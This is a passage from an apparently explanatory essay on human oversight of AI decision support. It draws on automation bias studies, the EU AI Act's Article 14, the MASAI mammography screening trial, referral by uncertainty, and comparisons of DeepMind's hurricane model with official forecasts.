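Order can't explain every difference, because the trauma doctors also had more training than the nursing students and faced different decisions. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites two older studies, one in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and one in which they depended on it less.

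In a real emergency, designers can't freely choose whether the AI gives its advice before or after the clinicians form their own judgement. An AI can analyse a tissue sample before the pathologist opens the image, but it gets information about an injured child at the same time as the doctors do. If the AI waits for all the findings, its recommendation may come after the team has decided. An earlier recommendation is more likely to influence the team but rests on less evidence.

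### When people take longer

Giving people more time may not lead them to check the AI's advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 laypeople diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, advised by an AI that was right about 70% of the time. About half could earn a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. The rest had less to gain and read that it was mild.

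The people with more at stake spent longer on each diagnosis when they had AI advice, yet they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Among those with less at stake, the odds of keeping a correct answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each step up in decision time. In the high-stakes group the odds stayed about the same, which suggests that extra time made almost no difference. The study nevertheless describes this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

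The creatures were deliberately confusing, and the participants had only a short tutorial. Someone who can't tell a healthy creature from a sick one may gain nothing from looking for another ten seconds. A nurse with two free minutes who can get new evidence, such as by measuring the patient's blood pressure again, is much better placed to benefit from the extra time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

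European law will require many medical AI systems to have human oversight. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
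- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires hospitals and other organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the EU published in July 2026, amended the Act. According to Mondaq, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The second group includes medical devices, according to National Law Review.

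Some nurses will have worked with such systems for years by then. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a 2026 study, describes a 1,050-bed hospital in western Romania where software has scored patients for signs of deterioration since September 2024 and sent alerts to the nurses' stations. According to the study, the system will probably count as high-risk. The hospital already treats it that way and has written its own procedure for using it.

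Article 14 deals thoroughly with an overseer's power over a machine. Participants in the nurse study already had that power, since they could have ignored every prediction. They went wrong because they did not recognise the bad predictions, so a stop button would not have helped them.

The five abilities also don't cover how much time the overseer has, although a duty to make oversight effective could reasonably include allowing enough of it. Suppose the software sends a nurse 40 ratings an hour, and checking one against the patient's chart takes three minutes. Even with no other work, the nurse could check only 20 of them and would oversee the other 20 in name only.

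Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the law handles automation bias. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the Act's history doesn't explain why. The system's provider has the duty to make overseers aware of the bias, but the causes also lie in the system's design and the setting where people use it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for example, but it can't decide how many patients each nurse in a hospital looks after. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. The pathologists' results support part of this criticism, because an expert who knows about automation bias still has to work out which of the AI's estimates are wrong.

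### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of such algorithms and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. People can't reliably judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and they often override it when it is right.

Green also argues that such rules can then do harm by reassuring the public that someone is checking, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch it. That person may have full authority to step in but lack the time or evidence to use it well.

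The medical experiments support Green's first point only in part. The nurse study supports it very clearly, but most of the trauma doctors kept their right answers, and the pathologists were more accurate with AI than without it even when they had only 10 seconds. People can sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, but a law can't establish in advance whether a particular group of nurses will catch a particular system's mistakes.

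Green proposes making the institution responsible before it starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. This process suits a welfare office better than a hospital that wants to update its warning software every few months, but requiring evidence would suit both.

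Joint Activity Testing is one way to get that evidence. Morey and colleagues similarly criticise Article 14 for calling for human oversight without examining how the AI changes people's judgement. They would test the nurses and the software together before a hospital adopts the software. For example, a hospital could give its nurses 200 past cases in which the software made 40 mistakes. If the nurses catch 12, the hospital knows that their oversight catches less than a third of the software's mistakes.

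Others would redesign the oversight so that less depends on someone noticing an error. Options from the experiments include asking for the nurse's own rating first when there is time, or organising the patient's data without a prediction. The software could also withhold its advice on the kinds of cases where tests have shown it to be weak. The nurse would then not have to spot those errors, but this does nothing about errors the tests did not reveal.

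Doctors who have a legal right to override the AI may still be afraid to use it. Several trauma doctors worried that going against a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or cause legal trouble, and one surgical resident expected to be more afraid than a senior doctor to contradict the AI. Hospital policies that state who is liable when a doctor disagrees with the software could reduce this fear, and Mastrianni and colleagues recommend them.

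Even a good test may overstate how many errors people will catch at work. In these experiments the AI gave poor advice in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, which regularly reminded participants to doubt it. A hospital should buy software that is wrong far less often, and a nurse who has not seen it fail for three months may stop checking for errors. Planting false ratings on the ward to keep nurses alert, as is done with false threats for baggage screeners, would be dangerous. Hospitals could instead include AI failures in regular training on past cases, and repeat the test after a year to see whether nurses still catch as many errors.

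## Mammograms sorted by an AI's risk score

Radiologists read screening mammograms after the woman has left, so they have far more time than a trauma team and can take longer over a difficult image or ask a colleague about it. The task is also fairly well structured. The goal is to find cancers, the choice is whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a biopsy usually shows whether a recall was right. Cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. Researchers can use these results to estimate how likely an AI is to be wrong about a particular image, and a screening programme can use the estimate to decide how much human attention the image gets.

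### Two radiologists for every woman

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening examination. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment. Either can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer found for about 2,270 extra readings, or about 45 hours of work at 50 readings an hour.

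Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and even two radiologists reading the same mammogram miss some cancers. German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. When a cancer appears between two screenings, the earlier mammogram turns out to show highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of cases.

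### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the examinations that need a second reader. Almost 106,000 women took part at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer assigned each examination at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see:

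- One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
- For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists had instructions to read the images without these marks first.
- The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. The radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.

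A radiologist looked at every image, and only people could recall a woman for further tests. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on the cancers that appeared later.

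| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

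Sorting mammograms by an AI's risk score cut the number of readings by 44%. Screening also found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI, and they did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" without mentioning this uncertainty.

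The benefit of finding the 76 extra cancers is also uncertain. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Most were small, and finding them early may still save lives. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds could show whether finding more small cancers now leads to fewer advanced ones.

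### What the scores separated

Lång and colleagues reported how the cancers were spread across the scores for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 610 hours on mammograms with the lowest scores and found six cancers. They spent about 115 hours on those with the highest score, all of which they read twice, and found 208. However, the table counts only cancers that the radiologists found, and they may have looked less carefully at an image with a score of 2.

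One argument against letting the software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms by itself is that radiologists sometimes have information the software lacks. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were due to a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme could deal with this by sending every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist, whatever her score. Lång and colleagues also point out that the law is unclear about software that reads images without a radiologist.

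The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women the software had flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' decisions with keeping false alarms low.

In MASAI, the AI sorted the examinations and also showed radiologists its scores and marks. The sorting clearly reduced the reading workload. The scores and marks probably contributed more to the extra cancers detected, because removing a second reader should not by itself increase detection.

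The trial also took place at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A different use of AI, replacing one of the two radiologists, found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading in a trial described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. A much larger test has just begun in Britain, where the NHS will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

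### Chow's rule

Referral by uncertainty means sorting cases by how likely the machine is to be wrong and sending the doubtful ones to people. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on pattern recognition, published the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine should decline to classify a case when the expected penalty for an error is greater than the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 2 for a review by a person, the machine should refer every case in which its chance of error is above 2%.

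This assumes that the review always gives the right answer. People make mistakes too, so the machine should refer a case only when

**machine's chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review + person's chance of error × cost of an error**

If the person is wrong 1% of the time, the right side is 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, so the machine should refer cases where its own chance of error is above 3%.

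Suppose there are 1,000 cases. The machine has a 0.5% chance of error on each of 900 cases and a 10% chance on each of the other 100.

| Who decides | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| The machine decides all 1,000 | 450 + 1,000 = 1,450 |
| A person decides all 1,000 | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 |
| The machine decides 900 and refers 100 | 450 + 300 = 750 |

Referral is much cheaper than either alternative, even though the person is more accurate than the machine on average.

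The calculation should use the person's error rate on the referred cases, which are often hard for people too. If that rate is 9%, the expected loss is 2 + 9 = 11 for each review and 10 for the machine's decision. The machine should then decide even these cases unless somebody can get better evidence.

An MRI scan can provide better evidence in breast screening. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports on a trial in which an AI picked out high-risk women whose mammograms had looked normal. Among those who then had an MRI, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. A second radiologist would have been very unlikely to achieve this by looking at the same mammogram.

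The drawbacks of review include any harm caused by the delay. This harm is small when a mammogram waits until the afternoon, but it can be large when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance while waiting for an answer.

MASAI used a fixed cut-off instead of calculating costs in this way. It sorted examinations by their risk of cancer, which is not quite the same as uncertainty. A case with a 99% risk would involve little uncertainty. In screening, the risk is never that high, so risk and uncertainty generally rise together. Even among the examinations flagged as extra high risk, radiologists found cancer in only 28%.

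### Badly calibrated scores and new kinds of case

The rule works only if the machine's stated chance of error is accurate. A score is well calibrated if, for example, the machine is wrong on about 3% of the cases to which it assigns a 3% chance of error. Suppose a machine reports a 1% chance of error for each of 10,000 cases but is wrong on 5% of them. With the costs above, the rule leaves all 10,000 to the machine. Its 500 errors cost 50,000, whereas having a person review every case would have cost 30,000.

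A score can also be right on average but badly wrong for one group. Imagine 1,000 cases for which the machine reports a 2% chance of error, and it does make 20 errors. Of these cases, 950 come from the usual scanner, and the machine is wrong on about 1% of them. The other 50 come from a new scanner, and it is wrong on about 21% of those. The machine refers none of these 50 cases to a person, although all of them should be referred.

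New kinds of case are especially difficult because the software may not give them a high error estimate. It learned to estimate error from past cases, and if none of them resembled the new one, its estimate can be low but unreliable. The software may therefore treat the case that most needs a person as routine. In MASAI, 368 examinations got no score, mostly because of software failures, and went to ordinary double reading. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't catch an image that the software scores without trouble and gets wrong.

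Even moving to a new population can change how scores are distributed. Transpara's scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% of the Swedish ones scored 10. The program may still have ranked the women correctly, but a hospital that had staffed for 10% would have had more radiologists than it needed. If 15% had scored 10, it would have had too few.

Checking calibration is slow in screening because a missed cancer may take two years to appear, although a false alarm is found within weeks. The software may have changed by then, so Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms and test new versions on images from women whose outcomes they already know.

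### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

Referral by uncertainty divides cases between people and machines. Many hospitals would rather show doctors the AI's opinion on every case and let them combine it with their own. To test how well this works, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

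The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a problem was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its opinion as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

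An invented case illustrates the second mistake. Before looking at an X-ray, a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia. A faint shadow raises this to 30%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 40%. Treating the two estimates as independent evidence would count the shadow twice and give a combined probability of about 72%, when the answer should stay somewhere around 30% or 40%.

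Because of these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, but not both. The AI would decide the cases where it was confident, and radiologists would take most of the uncertain ones without seeing the AI's prediction. For one common finding, radiologists would handle about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, and fewer if it was less harmful. Showing radiologists the prediction also slowed them by about 4%.

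Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reached a similar conclusion about people checking facts online in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest. In that experiment, people did see the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases, but this added almost no benefit.

David Autor, an economist, and James Manyika, a Google executive, blame the X-ray software in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). They argue that it was built to replace a radiologist's reading, so it offered a number and no way to discuss it. They would build tools for collaboration instead. They also write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but the finding was that it did not change on average.

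Their criticism is fair, but limited. Moehring similarly suggested, in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), training AI to look for information that people don't already have, so that they don't count the same evidence twice. But the possible gain in the X-ray study was modest. A perfect combination of the two opinions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. A hospital that can't yet get a better tool may benefit from dividing the cases.

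MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's scores and did very well, but we can't tell whether dividing the cases between radiologists and software would have worked better or worse. The trial compared them only with radiologists who had no AI, and had no group in which software cleared the low scores alone. The Swedish radiologists also had up to 20 months to get used to the software, whereas those in the X-ray study saw 50 examples beforehand. Hernström and colleagues suspect that this practice helped, since the increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial.

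### Fewer ordinary cases

Dividing cases between software and radiologists changes what the radiologists practise on. If software had cleared every examination scored 1 to 7 in the first part of MASAI, radiologists in the AI group would have read about three quarters fewer examinations. They would have found a cancer in one of every 39 that remained, compared with one in 164 across the whole group. They would also have seen far fewer healthy breasts, and recognising an abnormal breast depends partly on knowing how much healthy ones vary. Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer use could therefore apply to them.

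The best-known evidence of such a loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

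A fall of six percentage points is worrying, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the periods before and after, so the patients may have differed. The endoscopists were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first period. AI usually raises this figure, so something else may have changed as well.

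Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over more than 2,000 examinations. The endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, a habit that could disappear after a few weeks without it. The AI helped them with whole examinations rather than removing the easy ones, so the study is only indirect evidence about sorting.

MASAI can't settle whether using AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading, because its radiologists kept practising without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they spent about half of their sessions on ordinary double reading. If AI had weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this. Screening found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group among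 the first 80,000 participants and, by subtraction, about 4.6 per 1,000 among the rest. Chance could easily explain the difference.

A screening programme could keep the die, or at least reserve some sessions for reading without AI. It could also safely mix in old mammograms with known outcomes, since no patient is waiting for the result. At 50 readings an hour, 1,000 old mammograms a year would take each radiologist about 20 hours. If 100 of them contained hard-to-see cancers, the results would show fairly quickly whether the radiologists could still find them.

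## Hurricane forecasting and what is left for human judgement

Hurricane forecasters have hours to prepare each forecast, so their main difficulty is uncertainty rather than time pressure. Many people assume that uncertain work suits human experts better than machines, and Cummings's ladder from skill to expertise is based on the same idea. Hurricanes are a good test of this idea because people and AI now forecast the same storms, and anyone can check within days which forecast was closer. A radiologist, by comparison, may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer.

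### People and AI in the 2026 season

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's track (where it will go) and strength (its maximum wind speed) every six hours, up to five days ahead. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, compared these official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's AI model in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to 6 September, the AI was ahead on track by as much as 30% at five days, and about level on strength. The NHC's own results for the year before, which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, set out, were closer:

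| Storms | Track | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantic, 2025 | AI slightly ahead up to three days | NHC ahead at 12 hours and four days, otherwise about level |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | AI ahead from two to five days | NHC about level with the best blends of models |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | AI ahead, by up to 30% at five days | About level |

Official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 missed the storm's position by about 300 km on average, so an error 30% smaller would be about 210 km.

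According to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), the AI still led in track accuracy in both oceans in mid-October. The NHC published its 2025 results on 30 March 2026, so a full official comparison for 2026 is probably months away. It will provide little evidence about strong Atlantic storms, because the season had only one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

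Conventional models, which solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, first predicted that Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore on 9 October. But according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the NHC's forecasts of the storm's strength were better than the AI's.

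DeepMind published a paper about the model in *Nature* in August. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). This large improvement is measured against other models, not human forecasters.

NHC forecasters look at the models, including DeepMind's, before they write the official forecast, so Lowry's comparison tests whether people can improve on the models' output. In 2026, the official track forecasts were less accurate on average than the best model the forecasters had.

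### What forecasters do with the models

Forecasters decide how much weight to give each model for a particular storm. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that Dan Brown, who heads operations at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. On 25 August 2026, for example, an NHC forecaster saw the models shifting a Pacific storm's track southward. This made sense for a weakening storm, so the forecaster moved the official track south too, placing it closest to DeepMind's average.

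A blend of models works well when their errors cancel out. Suppose one model puts a storm 60 km too far east and another puts it 40 km too far west. Their average is 10 km too far east. But if both are too far west by those amounts, their average is 50 km out, which is worse than the second model alone. For Isaias, the main physics models were both too far west and at least a day late, so giving them more weight would have made the forecast worse.

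Forecasters also have to recognise implausible output. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple calculation from past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength. A forecaster who knows this can use the model's track forecast and ignore its wind speed forecast.

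Software can also easily correct a steady error. In tests on 2025 storms, the European centre's correction cut the error in strength to a third. The NHC's HCCA program blends the models and adjusts for their past biases, and it had the best strength forecasts in Lowry's comparison. Human judgement is more useful when a model goes wrong in a new way. Lowry (2025) reports in *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* that the main American physics model did badly in 2025 and that it was not clear why.

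Official forecasts change more gradually than most models' do. Before Hurricane Lowell passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026, its expected track shifted well to the east. DeepMind's forecasts had a smaller average error than the NHC's, but at first they jumped back and forth while the NHC's moved steadily east. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because a town on the edge of the danger zone can't evacuate, return and evacuate again every six hours. Part of the AI's lead in track accuracy therefore reflects a human choice, though nobody has published an estimate of how large that part is.

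Finally, forecasters warn people. The NHC issues a watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds or flooding are expected, and a warning about 36 hours before. Its director, Michael Brennan, told NPR that forecasters translate the forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to. For someone in a beach house, how deep the water may get matters more than the exact position of the storm's centre.

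### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists worked out together when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They named two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough that some signs reliably go with some outcomes.
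- The expert has had the chance to learn those regularities, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

Experienced nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions and sometimes detect an infection before a blood test does. People who pick individual stocks generally don't meet the first. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

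A regular environment can still be uncertain. A poker player doesn't know the next card, but the odds are stable and players learn to use them over thousands of hands. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where a hurricane will be in five days, but the same physics governs every storm. NHC forecasters also get plenty of feedback. They issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025 and found out how good each one was within five days.

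These conditions also suit machine learning, which depends on regular patterns and recorded outcomes. DeepMind trained its model on nearly 5,000 past storms and a huge archive of global weather data. The Atlantic and eastern Pacific had 31 named storms in 2025, so a forecaster would need about 160 such seasons to observe nearly 5,000.

People don't necessarily have an advantage over machines when the environment is less regular. Kahneman and Klein noted that simple formulas often beat experts there, because the formulas pick up weak signs and apply them consistently. Feedback can also be too slow for anyone to learn much, as when a researcher judges which AI research proposals are worth pursuing. In such work the expert's intuition is no more trustworthy than the machine's output, and may be less so.

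### The professor's broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, showed in the 1950s that simple formulas often predict behaviour at least as well as clinicians do. He also described a case in which people should overrule the formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because none of the 750 cases its makers used to build and check it included one.

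Anyone can see without further data that the formula is now wrong. But people often see broken legs that aren't there. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right, and 10 of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg. Someone who overrules it only in those 10 cases raises the total to 910. If the same person also overrules it in 50 ordinary cases, 45 of which it had right, they lose 45 correct answers and gain 5. The total falls to 870, which is worse than never overruling the formula.

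**Overruling a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.** In the example, only 15 of the 60 overrides were right.

Most of the evidence suggests that people overrule formulas and algorithms too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), reviewed research in which clinicians could depart from a formula, and concluded that they made more wrong changes than right ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), studied bail judges and found that 90% of them did worse when they overrode an algorithm than it would have. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

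The size of the change seems to matter too. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Large adjustments by staff tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. This fits Meehl's example. A planner who doubles a forecast usually has a definite reason, such as a sales promotion, whereas one who adds 3% may have none.

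Hurricane forecasters have a better record than the judges when they predict rapid strengthening, an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts by dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. A forecaster who predicts 20 episodes and is right about 12, but misses 18 others, scores 12 ÷ 38, or 0.32. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans. But DeepMind's model only came into use in 2025, so the comparison is mostly with older models.

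Feedback may explain much of this difference. Forecasters who overrule a model learn within a day or two whether they were right to, but judges who keep a defendant in jail never learn whether that person would have come back for trial.

Broken legs are also less of a problem for AI than they were for Meehl's formula. An AI trained on ordinary text can work out that someone with a broken leg will probably stay at home, even without records of injured cinema-goers, but somebody still has to tell it that the leg is broken.

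### Diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests

A machine can gather some information for itself. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, asks questions and orders tests instead of waiting for a complete file. It imitates a panel of doctors with different approaches to a case, according to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

In the first large test, in 2025, it diagnosed 85% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors managed 19.9%. The comparison was hardly fair, since the doctors had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out. A new study, published in *Science* in October 2026, gave doctors reference materials. Microsoft AI reported these results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*:

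| Simulated cases | AI correct | Generalist doctors correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the journal | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors' results are better than in 2025, but the AI is still far ahead. Its lead on the more typical cases matters more, because critics could dismiss the journal's cases as puzzles that few doctors meet. These results count against the claim that uncertainty favours people, because the AI did better than the doctors when both started with incomplete information and had to decide what to find out next.

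Simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis uncertain in a hospital. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and written up the findings. A real patient may forget a symptom, hide a drinking habit or look much sicker than you would expect from the numbers. Tests also take time, and they sometimes hurt people or go wrong.

The mix of patients differs too, because every case in a medical journal has a diagnosis worth publishing. Suppose 2 in 1,000 patients with headaches have a rare disease, and the AI finds both but also suspects it in 5% of the others. About 50 people without the disease would then go for tests they don't need. Testing the AI on journal cases, where everyone is ill, can't reveal this problem.

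The study also compared doctors with the AI. It did not compare doctors who use the AI with doctors who don't, which is the comparison a hospital needs if it wants to keep its doctors in the loop.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected such comparisons in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which teams on average did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. Two of the experiments show how the result depends on who is better at the start:

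| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people sometimes overruled an AI that was better than they were, but with the birds they knew enough to recognise many of its mistakes and could use its help where they were unsure. The experiments as a whole followed the same pattern. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no clear difference.

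Most of the experiments were about decisions. In a few, people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image. These showed a small gain on average, but there were too few of them to be sure the gain was real.

The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. As AI improves, adding a person should make the results worse on more tasks. On the other hand, people can now question an AI in conversation, which few of the experiments allowed. No later meta-analysis has overturned the main finding, and Turchi and colleagues rely on it in their 2026 review.

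The hurricane results fit this pattern. For track, DeepMind's model is clearly the best source, and the official forecasts are less accurate than the model. For strength, no source is best for every storm, and forecasters can sometimes beat all of them. They did so with Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Five days before Melissa hit Jamaica, when it was still a weak tropical storm with 40-knot winds, the NHC predicted winds of 125 knots. That was much too low, as the winds reached 160 knots, but the NHC's errors in strength were smaller than those of every model up to four days ahead. One storm is weak evidence, but it shows that a team can beat its best member outside a laboratory.

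### Three reasons for leaving a task to people

People give three reasons for having a person do a task rather than a machine: people are more accurate, they have information the machine lacks, or the choice involves values and responsibility. Distinguishing these reasons is useful because new technology can remove one without weakening the others.

Accuracy is a good reason to keep people on a task they do better than a machine, and forecasting rapid strengthening may still be such a task. But people can lose that advantage within a season. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* states that the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model, which was true of the older models but is no longer true of DeepMind's track forecasts. The NHC publishes the figures that show this, but few hospitals or courts test their staff against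 a machine every year, so they could go on relying on an advantage that has disappeared.

Even if people or machines have a real advantage, it may hold in only some cases. Referring cases according to their uncertainty, as with the mammograms, could then work better than giving them all to people or all to machines.

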